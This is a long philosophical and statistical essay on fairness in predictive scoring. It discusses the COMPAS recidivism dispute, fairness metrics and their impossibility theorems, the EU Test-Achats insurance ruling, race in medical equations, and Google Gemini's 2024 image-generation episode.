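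In 1997 Hellman wrote about a starker case, in which American insurers denied cover to battered women or charged them more. The insurers could defend this with correct statistics, because women whose husbands had beaten them were more likely to be injured again. But the women lost their insurance, or paid more for it, because of their husbands' violence.

Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one. A lender who ignored income would make loans that people could not afford, which would leave some victims of past injustice worse off. It can also be hard to show which injustice caused which difference. Eidelson avoids that problem by looking at consequences. He argues that lenders should care whether their tools help keep wealth divided along racial lines, because such a division does harm.

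Hellman's argument explains another part of the objection to the parole score. Families in heavily policed neighbourhoods will have more convictions for the same behaviour, and the score will pass this disadvantage on to the prisoner. The argument doesn't support an objection to the careful 18-year-old's higher premium, because that premium doesn't result from an earlier wrong against young drivers.

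### Moral encroachment

People usually assume that only evidence bears on what it is reasonable to believe. Moral encroachment is the view that moral stakes matter too, so that we need more evidence for a belief about someone if a mistake would wrong or harm that person. Rima Basu and Sarah Moss are two of its best-known defenders. Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) that beliefs can wrong people even if no one acts on them. Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that we should often keep in mind, when forming opinions about people, that they may be exceptions to the statistics.

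Philosophers often discuss a 1995 incident in which the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a White woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. A defender of moral encroachment can say that even if nearly all the Black men in the building that evening worked there, the woman was not justified in believing that Franklin did. On this view, she needed better evidence than a statistic because a mistake would insult him.

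An obvious objection is that the bank only has to believe there is a 10 per cent chance that an applicant will default, not that she will. Its records support this figure however much the loan matters to her. Moss extends her view to beliefs about probabilities, so she could reply that the bank doesn't know even this probability if it has ignored ways in which the applicant might differ from the group. But the bank still has to decide whether to lend. It seems simpler to say that we need more evidence before we act when the stakes are high, and that the stakes don't affect our estimate of the probability.

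Stakes can also be high on both sides. The parole board has reason to demand strong evidence before it believes that the prisoner is dangerous, because his liberty depends on it, and before it believes that he is safe, because he might harm someone. Even if the board has too little evidence for either belief, it must decide whether to release him.

### "Not calculable"

Leo XIV writes in paragraph 128 of his encyclical that "A person's future is not calculable", which seems to rule out predictive scores. He says the future depends on a person's freedom, which God's grace elevates, and on the relationships the person cultivates. The paragraph mainly contrasts Christian hope with the hope that technology will enhance human beings, but it also warns that a technology which "merely classifies and optimizes what already exists" can become an obstacle to change. Leo XIV adds that an error is only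 a flaw to be corrected for an algorithm, whereas it can lead a person to change profoundly.

Most scores estimate how often people in a group do something, not what a particular person will do, so the claim does not count against prediction as such. If 7 of every 10 people with a certain score reoffend, the score can be accurate even if a particular prisoner with that score never does. Orwat likewise observes that what AI researchers call a prediction is the assignment of a person to a statistical category. The bank's figure of 10 defaults in 100 is therefore compatible with every borrower's freedom. Rejecting all prediction would also mean rejecting a doctor's prognosis, and nothing in the paragraph suggests that Leo XIV wants that.

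Leo XIV's claim has more force against acting on a prediction alone. A parole board that keeps a man in prison because of his score, without asking how he has changed, treats his future as already settled by his category. Eidelson's requirement that predictions leave room for choice supports a similar conclusion without appealing to grace. The use of relatives' records looks especially bad because Leo XIV counts relationships among the things that can change a person's future, whereas the score counts a prisoner's family only as a risk.

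This supports letting old scores expire and allowing people to apply again with new evidence. The board can't decide whom to release on this basis, because a future that nobody can calculate may turn out well or badly.

### The Test-Achats ruling

The European Union's highest court has struck down a rule that let insurers treat men and women differently when good statistics supported it. A 2004 directive required insurers to stop using sex to set premiums and benefits in new contracts, but it let member states make an exception. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2011), a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, states could allow differences if "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exception, and on 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice declared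 the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reported insurers' complaints that their prices rested on solid actuarial evidence and that some groups would now pay more. *Insurance*, a note on the ruling by the law firm CMS, gave examples. Women drivers had paid less because they had fewer accidents, and men had received larger annuities because they die younger. The court did not find these statistics wrong, but after its ruling women drivers' premiums would probably rise and men's annuities would probably shrink.

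The court's reasoning was fairly narrow. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court accepted that the EU could introduce equal premiums gradually, but objected that the exception had no time limit. Some lawyers read more into the judgment. *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits*, a case note in the German Law Journal, interprets it as holding that pricing by sex is direct discrimination and cannot be justified. *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business* (Lima Rego, 2014) describes a sharp break from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports. The ruling rejected that view for pricing by sex, but did not affect pricing by age.

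The right to be treated as an individual is a poor defence of the ruling, because the ruling made insurers judge people as members of a larger group. An insurer that had based a careful 18-year-old woman's premium on the risk for young women now had to base it on the risk for all young people. This was a less accurate guide to her own risk, and she probably paid more. A better defence is that equality between men and women was worth some loss of accuracy, but that does not help her with the part of her premium that depends on her age.

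## Why measures of fairness conflict

In the Test-Achats ruling, the Court of Justice accepted somewhat less accurate insurance prices so that insurers would treat men and women alike. Computer scientists have proposed many formulas to define exactly what treating groups alike means, which anyone can check by comparing a system's predictions with what happened. In 2016, researchers proved that some of the most appealing formulas can almost never be satisfied at the same time.

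### Five measures

Suppose a court uses software to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Let $Y=1$ if a defendant reoffends and $Y=0$ if not. Let $\hat Y=1$ if the software flags the defendant as high risk and $\hat Y=0$ if not, and let $G$ be the defendant's group, $a$ or $b$. Then $P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)$ is the share of group $a$ that the software flags.

Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive the favourable decision, which here means that the software flags the same share of each:

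$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=b)$$

Statistical parity rests on the idea that an impartial system spreads benefits and burdens evenly across groups, even if the groups differ. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks this suits hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that if one group reoffends more often, even software that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate statistical parity.

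Equalised odds concerns mistakes. The false positive rate is the number of people the software wrongly flags, divided by everyone who does not reoffend. The false negative rate is the number of reoffenders it fails to flag, divided by all reoffenders. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

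On this view, people who behave in the same way should face the same chance of a flag, whichever group they belong to.

Predictive parity concerns how far a judge can trust a flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and predictive parity requires it to be equal:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,G=a)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,G=b)$$

Calibration applies the same idea to software that gives each person a score $S$ between 0 and 1. For every score $s$,

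$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=a)=P(Y=1\mid S=s,G=b)=s$$

If risk scores are calibrated, 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 should reoffend in each group. Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity, because one group's flagged members may mostly score just above the cut-off while the other group's score much higher.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012, which compares people instead of groups. For any two people $x$ and $x'$,

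$$D(M(x),M(x'))\le d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, $M(x)$ is the set of chances that person $x$ has of receiving each possible decision, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. Similar people must therefore get similar treatment. Choosing $d$ is difficult, and *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central open problem. People hoped a formula would settle questions such as whether two defendants with the same number of arrests are similar if one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, but choosing $d$ requires answering those questions first.

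All five measures are meant to capture the idea that group membership should make no difference, but they compare different sets of people. Equalised odds compares people who behave alike, while predictive parity and calibration compare people about whom the software makes the same prediction. Demographic parity compares whole groups without holding anything constant. The maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle which measure to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it could mean that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

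### The COMPAS dispute

The two readings collided in 2016 over the COMPAS risk tool. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged. The results for Black and White defendants come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

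| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The software flagged Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk almost twice as often as White ones, and it was much more likely to fail to flag White reoffenders than Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people, although it does not ask about race.

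Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the software was equally predictive for both races, since about 60 per cent of flagged defendants in each group reoffended. It called the uneven errors a "natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ. ProPublica accepted the arithmetic but replied that Northpointe was looking at the matter as a judge would, and that a defendant who will not reoffend would see it differently. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom the reporters consulted, agreed that the same score might be unbiased from the judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

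Chouldechova showed that if flagged defendants get a penalty $t_{max}$ and the others get $t_{min}$, then among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is $t_{max}-t_{min}$ multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If judges jailed flagged defendants for 60 days and everyone else for 10, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about 11 days longer in jail, on average, than White defendants who would not have reoffended.

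*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake that neither side noticed. ProPublica correctly left out non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years, but it kept 998 reoffenders whom it should have left out for the same reason. Without them, the share who reoffended falls from 51 to 43 per cent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for White defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55 and 49 per cent. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The correction therefore does not settle the dispute, but it shows that a COMPAS flag was a good deal less reliable than either side had said, and was wrong about half the time for White defendants.

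### The arithmetic of the conflict

Both sides could be right about the figures because an identity connects them. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the software correctly flags $pN(1-FNR)$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing this by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

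$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

If software has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates $p$, its false positive rates must usually differ. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and the software has a PPV of 75 per cent and an FNR of 25 per cent in both, its false positive rates are 25 per cent in the first group and 6.25 per cent in the second.

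| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 375 | 150 |
| Missed | 125 | 50 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 125 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 6.25% |

In both groups, three of every four flags are correct and the software misses one in four reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The court could equalise these rates by wrongly flagging 150 more people in group B, but then only 150 of the 350 flags there, or 43 per cent, would be correct. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag less seriously when the defendant came from group B.

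The identity also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates can explain. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, the software had a PPV of 61 per cent and an FNR of 37 per cent. If it had achieved these figures for both races, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for White ones. Northpointe was right that there had to be a gap somewhere. But the real gap in false positive rates was larger, and the false negative rates also differed, at 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for White ones. The arithmetic did not require COMPAS to miss White reoffenders so much more often. Northpointe could reply that a single cut-off will miss more reoffenders in a group with lower scores, and that avoiding this would take better data or a separate cut-off for each race.

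Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked when scores can be calibrated in both groups while the average score for reoffenders is the same in each group, as is the average for non-reoffenders. Suppose that in both groups above, reoffenders have an average score of $x$ and everyone else has an average of $y$. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. For group A this gives $500x+500y=500$, so $y=1-x$. For group B it gives $200x+800y=200$, so $y=(1-x)/4$. Both can be true only if $x=1$ and $y=0$, so every reoffender must score 1 and everyone else 0.

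The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When the groups reoffend equally often, a court can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score. Those scores would be useless, and a more informative set may or may not exist. For yes-or-no flags, Chouldechova's identity allows one more exception. Software that never wrongly flagged anyone would have a PPV of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it missed many reoffenders.

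Asking for approximate fairness does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conditions can all approximately hold at once only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem applies no matter how someone arrives at the scores, so a parole board that relied on experience and intuition would face the same conflict.

### Hedden's coins

If the measures cannot all hold, perhaps fairness does not require all of them. Hedden looks for a prediction method that is plainly fair and then checks which measures it violates. In his example, each person randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, takes the number on the label as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above one half.

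In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The algorithm predicts heads for the 12 people with 0.75 coins in room A and the 10 people with 0.6 coins in room B. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, there are 10 heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rate is 10 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B, and the positive predictive value is 75 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration, yet nobody could reasonably complain that it had treated them unfairly because of their room.

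Hedden considers eleven measures of fairness and concludes that ten of them are not necessary for a fair prediction, though violating them may be evidence that something is wrong. He thinks the eleventh, calibration, may well be necessary. Without it, a score of 0.7 could mean a 70 per cent chance of the predicted outcome in one group and a 50 per cent chance in another, and anyone using the scores would have to read them differently for each group.

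Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and he limits his conclusion to predictions, leaving aside what people do with them. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. At least one difference matters for COMPAS, which infers a defendant's risk from what other people did, whereas the label on a coin gives that coin's own chance. Nobody in room B can therefore say that the algorithm should have looked more closely. A defendant who was wrongly flagged can say that better questions would have told her apart from those other people, and if such mistakes fall mainly on one race, she can ask why nobody looked for better questions. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are sometimes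 innocent, but not that they are innocent in her case.

Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose that 100 people from a minority apply for loans. Half of them have savings, and 90 per cent of these would repay, but only 50 per cent of the others would. A bank that ignored savings and gave all 100 a score of 0.7 would be calibrated, since 70 of them would repay. If it lent only to people who scored above 0.8, it would refuse them all, including the savers. A prejudiced lender could do this on purpose while using savings to pick out good borrowers in the majority. Sharad Goel argues more generally, in an abstract published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, a post on Gelman's blog, that calibration is usually desirable but gives little guarantee that decisions are equitable.

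### What a score means for one person

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual argument for calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever someone's group. Everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, software gives the score 8 to equal numbers of people from eight groups, defined by race, sex and age. Among people with this score, 80 per cent of Black people, White people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds have the outcome, but 92.5 per cent of men and 67.5 per cent of women do.

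In Hu's example, Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, has a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome seems to be 80 per cent if she is classed as a White person or a 20-year-old, 67.5 per cent as a woman, and 70 per cent as a 20-year-old White woman. A judge cannot work out from calibration by race which number to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has troubled them since the nineteenth century. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated in every possible group, because the people about whom the software is wrong are themselves a group.

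COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with high scores. A judge who relied on the calibration by race would therefore overestimate many women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Researchers have responded by calibrating scores in many overlapping groups at once. Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate but denies that it solves the problem, because some groups are always left out. Bias also becomes harder to check for. Ferrara notes that finer divisions leave fewer people in each group, so chance alone produces what looks like bias. If a group contains only 20 people who do not reoffend and the software's true false positive rate is 25 per cent, a test could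 easily show 15 or 35 per cent.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration by race guarantees each defendant a correctly interpreted score. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a court should avoid scores it knows to be misleading about a particular race. Even the modest claim may not apply in every setting. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case where miscalibration between groups is unfair and one where it is not, depending on how the scores affect people's interests. Overestimating the risk that members of one group will reoffend would harm them if it kept them in jail, but might benefit them if it got them a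 place in a training scheme.

### Caring equally about mistakes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, which they measure by the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each. If a court accepts many needless detentions in group A to avoid releasing one reoffender, but won't do the same in group B, it seems to care less about the freedom of people in group A.

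The ratio of false positives to false negatives avoids much of the conflict. In the worked example, the software makes 125 mistakes of each kind in group A and 50 of each kind in group B, so the ratio is 1 in both, even though the false positive rates are 25 and 6.25 per cent. Any two groups with the same PPV and FNR have the same ratio, whatever their base rates. COMPAS does badly by this standard, because its ratio for Black defendants is about twice its ratio for White defendants. ProPublica's figures give 805 false positives to 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, and 349 to 461 for White defendants, about 0.76. With Barenstein's correction, the ratios are roughly 2.1 and 1.1.

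Hedden's coin example shows how the ratio of false positives to false negatives could differ between groups without any lack of care. The algorithm uses the same cut-off in both rooms, but makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B. The ratio depends on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how much anyone cares. Babic and Johnson King can accept this, since they treat a difference in ratios only as prima facie evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, Northpointe would then have to show that the difference had an innocent cause, which seems a reasonable demand of a company that sells its product to courts.

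Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. The impossibility theorem does not rule out this standard, because the standard does not require equality. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of White defendants. Barenstein's correction widens the gap, to 62 and 69 per cent. By Lazar and Stone's standard, this gap makes COMPAS unfair only if Northpointe could have made such an improvement, and the court records cannot show whether it could.

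Lazar and Stone's test is harder to apply than a formula, because someone has to judge what counts as unreasonable. However, it gives developers the right task. A developer who has to equalise accuracy can do so by making the software worse for the group it serves well, which helps nobody and doesn't count towards meeting Lazar and Stone's test.

### Hinsch's single test

Hinsch (2026) thinks in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that there is one correct formal measure of fairness. On this view, a procedure treats people equally if its predictions are equally reliable across groups, both when it flags people and when it does not. This reverses Hinsch's earlier view, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, that error rates like those in equalised odds were an appropriate index of fairness.

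His main argument concerns what the decision-maker knows. The false positive rate is the chance of a flag for someone who will not reoffend, but a judge cannot know who that is, and would not need a prediction if he did. The judge can see the flag, so the relevant risk of error is the share of flagged people who turn out not to reoffend. Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he has no bomb. The passenger can work out his own chance of a false alarm from the false positive rate, but the security staff cannot, because they do not know that he has no bomb. Hinsch thinks it would be indefensible to demand that they never act on their own evidence when it differs from what passengers know about themselves.

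Hinsch adds that unequal error rates may come from biased software or merely from different base rates, and that one has to look at the predictive values to find out which. He also warns of "fairness shopping". If regulators accept several incompatible measures as equally good, companies will choose whichever suits their business. The bank in the discussion of the Rome Call above did this when it defended its loan model by picking its own definition of bias.

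The argument about knowledge explains how a judge should treat the defendant in court today. It is less convincing as a test of the procedure, because an auditor looking back after two years knows who reoffended and can check how the court treated those who did not. The passenger with no bomb has no claim to be let through on his word, but he might well object if the scanner stopped innocent people from his ethnic group four times as often as innocent people from other groups.

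Hinsch also calls equal predictive values an "indisputable" requirement, but Hedden's coin example casts doubt on this. In room A, predictions of heads are right 75 per cent of the time and predictions of tails 87.5 per cent, while in room B both are right 60 per cent of the time, even though the algorithm is perfectly fair. Hinsch would have to either explain why these people suffer discrimination or give up the claim that the requirement has no exceptions.

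Hinsch thinks justice requires more than equal predictive values. The software must also be reasonably accurate, which would count against the bank that ignored savings. Its consequences must also pass two tests of distributive justice, which are whether the burden on each person is proportionate and whether the overall pattern across society is just. So Hinsch could agree with ProPublica that it is unjust for so many harmless Black defendants to spend longer in jail, but he would not call this a fault in the procedure. This distinction affects the remedy, because if the fault lies in the consequences, the court could keep the software and stop using it to detain people.

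### What people prefer

Tong and colleagues asked people to rate the fairness of software for detecting cancer in patients of two races, A and B. Participants first learned how accurate a model was when trained on each race alone, for example 95 per cent for A and 85 per cent for B. They then rated three versions of a joint model on a scale from 1 to 7. One had the higher accuracy for both races, another had the average of the two accuracies for both, and the third kept the original difference.

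When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the difference. It clearly beat the version that split the difference, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was statistically weak. Preferences also depended on the training data. If the race with better results had supplied 3 or 20 times as much data, participants showed no clear preference, perhaps because the difference then looked like a result of data collection. If it had supplied less, they mostly preferred to keep the difference.

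This suggests that people care about why a gap exists, which none of the formulas includes. Puzzlingly, participants did not rate raising accuracy to 95 per cent for both races as fairer than leaving Race B at 85 per cent, even though it would help patients of Race B without harming those of Race A. The researchers suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point.

The study is weak evidence of what the public thinks of COMPAS. Of the 380 people who began the survey in the winter of 2023–24, only 85 gave answers that counted, and they were mostly young and technically trained. They judged overall accuracy, so they never had to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable predictions. Even a clear majority for one measure would not prove it right, since most of those voting would not be people the software classifies wrongly.

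### Which impartiality to choose

Ben Green and Lily Hu deny that the theorem is about fairness. In a 2018 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, they say that anyone who concludes from incompatible statistics that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". Chouldechova, who proved one version of the result, also calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

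Fairness involves much that these formulas leave out. The figures for COMPAS count arrests, so part of the difference in base rates may come from differences in policing. A tool could then satisfy predictive parity for arrests but violate it for crimes. The formulas also leave out what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova mentions risk tools meant to direct help to people likely to reoffend. If being flagged led to a job adviser instead of a longer stay in jail, people would have little reason to object to the gap in false positive rates.

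The measures became popular because they express complaints that people have. A harmless defendant in group A can object that their risk of being flagged is four times that of a harmless defendant in group B. If the court equalised those risks by flagging more people in group B, people in that group could object that they were now being detained on much weaker evidence. The theorem shows that no software can satisfy everyone as long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so the conflict is about fairness as well as statistics.

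On Gert's definition, nobody is impartial in general, only towards a certain group and in a certain respect. The impossibility theorem means that being impartial in one respect can rule out being impartial in another, so a duty of impartiality such as the Rome Call's cannot require every kind at once. It can still require an organisation to choose a kind that suits the decision and to defend that choice to the people who will be harmed by mistakes. When a score only informs a doctor or a judge who will look further, it matters most that the score is equally reliable for everyone. When a flag alone is enough to take away people's freedom, there is a much stronger case for equalising the false positive rate, because it measures the risk to those who have done nothing to deserve the loss.

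The theorem also does not justify every gap in error rates. Differences in base rates explain only part of the disparity in COMPAS's errors, and Northpointe must account for the rest. The part they do explain shrinks as predictions improve. If the software in the worked example had a PPV of 95 per cent and an FNR of 5 per cent, the false positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 per cent instead of 25 and 6.25. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the court would wrongly flag 35 people instead of 175.

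## Ignoring group membership or taking it into account

An employer who wants to be impartial between men and women can take two opposite approaches. One is to ignore protected attributes, as an orchestra does when musicians audition behind a screen. The other is to take them into account in order to find and correct whatever puts a group at a disadvantage.

The best argument for ignoring group membership is that someone who loses a job because of their race has been wronged, whatever good the employer hoped to do. Allowing helpful uses of race also means trusting officials and companies to tell helpful uses from harmful ones. A complete ban doesn't require that trust, and outsiders can check whether a company obeys it.

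The main objection is that a blind rule can still favour the group it was designed around. In the 1970s Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule didn't mention sex, but it excluded about 41 per cent of women and fewer than 1 per cent of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) the US Supreme Court rejected it because the state had not shown that guards needed to be this size. Alabama could have tested applicants' strength directly if the job required it.

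The best argument for taking group membership into account is that the same fact, such as an arrest, can mean different things in different groups. A decision-maker who ignores this will make mistakes that mostly fall on the same people, and one who knows about the mistakes and does nothing has in effect accepted them. The objection is that correcting for group membership means judging people by their group again. If a bank with a fixed sum to lend lowers its cut-off for one group, somebody in another group loses a loan.

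An organisation can consider group membership when it tests and designs a system, but ignore it when it decides about an individual. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed data on race to discover the bias in the hospital software, but the improved models they trained did not use race. This approach meets most of the objections on both sides, though American lawyers disagree about whether it is legal to redesign a system because of its racial effects.

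### Sex in criminal risk scores

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have the same record, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women will reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives them all a risk of 56 per cent, because 480 men and 80 women, or 560 of the 1,000, will reoffend. This is 4 percentage points too low for the men and 16 too high for the women, who are further from the average because there are fewer of them.

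Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the opposite complaint in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that COMPAS had violated his right to due process, partly by taking his sex into account. He had been charged in connection with a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge, who had seen COMPAS scores that rated him high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison. The Supreme Court found that using sex made the scores more accurate, which served both defendants and the justice system. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. It let judges continue to consult COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limits and said that a score must not determine the sentence.

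Accuracy had not been enough for the US Supreme Court in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, citing figures that showed police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 per cent of women. The court found the link too weak to justify the rule. Although the men were 11 times as likely to be arrested, 98 per cent of them had not been. *Loomis* differs because COMPAS combines sex with a defendant's own record, whereas Oklahoma judged young men by sex and age alone. Loomis also didn't argue that COMPAS denied him equal protection of the laws, the ground of the challenge in *Craig*.

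The court's reasoning in *Loomis* would justify too much if it applied to every attribute. Where police arrest Black people more often than White people with similar records, adding race to a risk score would improve its predictions of arrests and raise Black defendants' scores. Few people who support including sex in the score would accept this. They could reply that part of the racial gap in arrests comes from policing, so a score that included race would predict arrests better without predicting crime better. That seems right, but it means that accuracy on the available data isn't enough to justify using an attribute, and that we also need to know why the groups differ.

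### Race in medical predictions

Kidney disease shows how taking group membership into account can go wrong, even in medicine, where it might seem the better choice because patients usually want the most accurate prediction they can get. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied this estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level.

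In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the equation gave a Black patient 18 before the adjustment, his result became 20.9. He had to wait until his kidneys got worse, while anyone else with the same blood test, age and sex could join the queue. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney societies recommended a new equation that leaves out race but keeps age and sex. The national transplant network later told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Hospitals had to identify their Black patients to do this, so repairing the damage required taking race into account even though the new equation ignores it.

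Leaving race out can also do harm. Khor and colleagues (2023) built models to predict whether bowel cancer would return after surgery. The model without race missed about 12 per cent of recurrences among Hispanic patients and about 3 per cent among White patients. Including race and ethnicity reduced such gaps. A hospital that used the model without race to decide who needed closer follow-up would overlook a larger share of recurrences among Hispanic patients than among White patients.

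The two cases do not conflict if the aim is to treat each patient according to their actual condition. Race is a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference, and a better measurement can make it unnecessary. Kidney doctors, for example, can also measure cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. An equation that combines the two is more accurate and does not use race. Where nobody has found such a measurement, as may be true of the cancer model, leaving race out only hides the fact that one is missing.

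### Google's image generator and "difference awareness"

In February 2024 users found that Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people in German soldiers' uniforms from 1943. It also drew America's Founding Fathers as people of several races. Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

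Google had a good reason for the tuning. If the generator always draws a White man when a user asks for a doctor, it reproduces a stereotype the user didn't ask for. A request for a German soldier of 1943 is different because history limits the plausible answers. The generator applied the same correction to both requests, as a blind rule would have done, without accounting for the relevant differences. The episode therefore doesn't support the critics who took it as proof that taking group membership into account leads to absurdity.

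Angelina Wang and three colleagues at Stanford tested language models for this failing in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). In most fairness tests, a model scores well by giving the same answer whichever group a question mentions. Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in all, in which some questions call for treating groups differently and others do not. Half of the sets concern facts, such as that US law on compulsory military service covers men but not women. The other half concern values, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists does more harm than calling girls terrorists.

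The researchers scored each model on two measures. Difference awareness is how often the model distinguishes between groups when it should. Contextual awareness is how often the model is right when it distinguishes between groups. A model that always treated groups differently would score perfectly on the first measure but badly on the second, much like Google's image generator.

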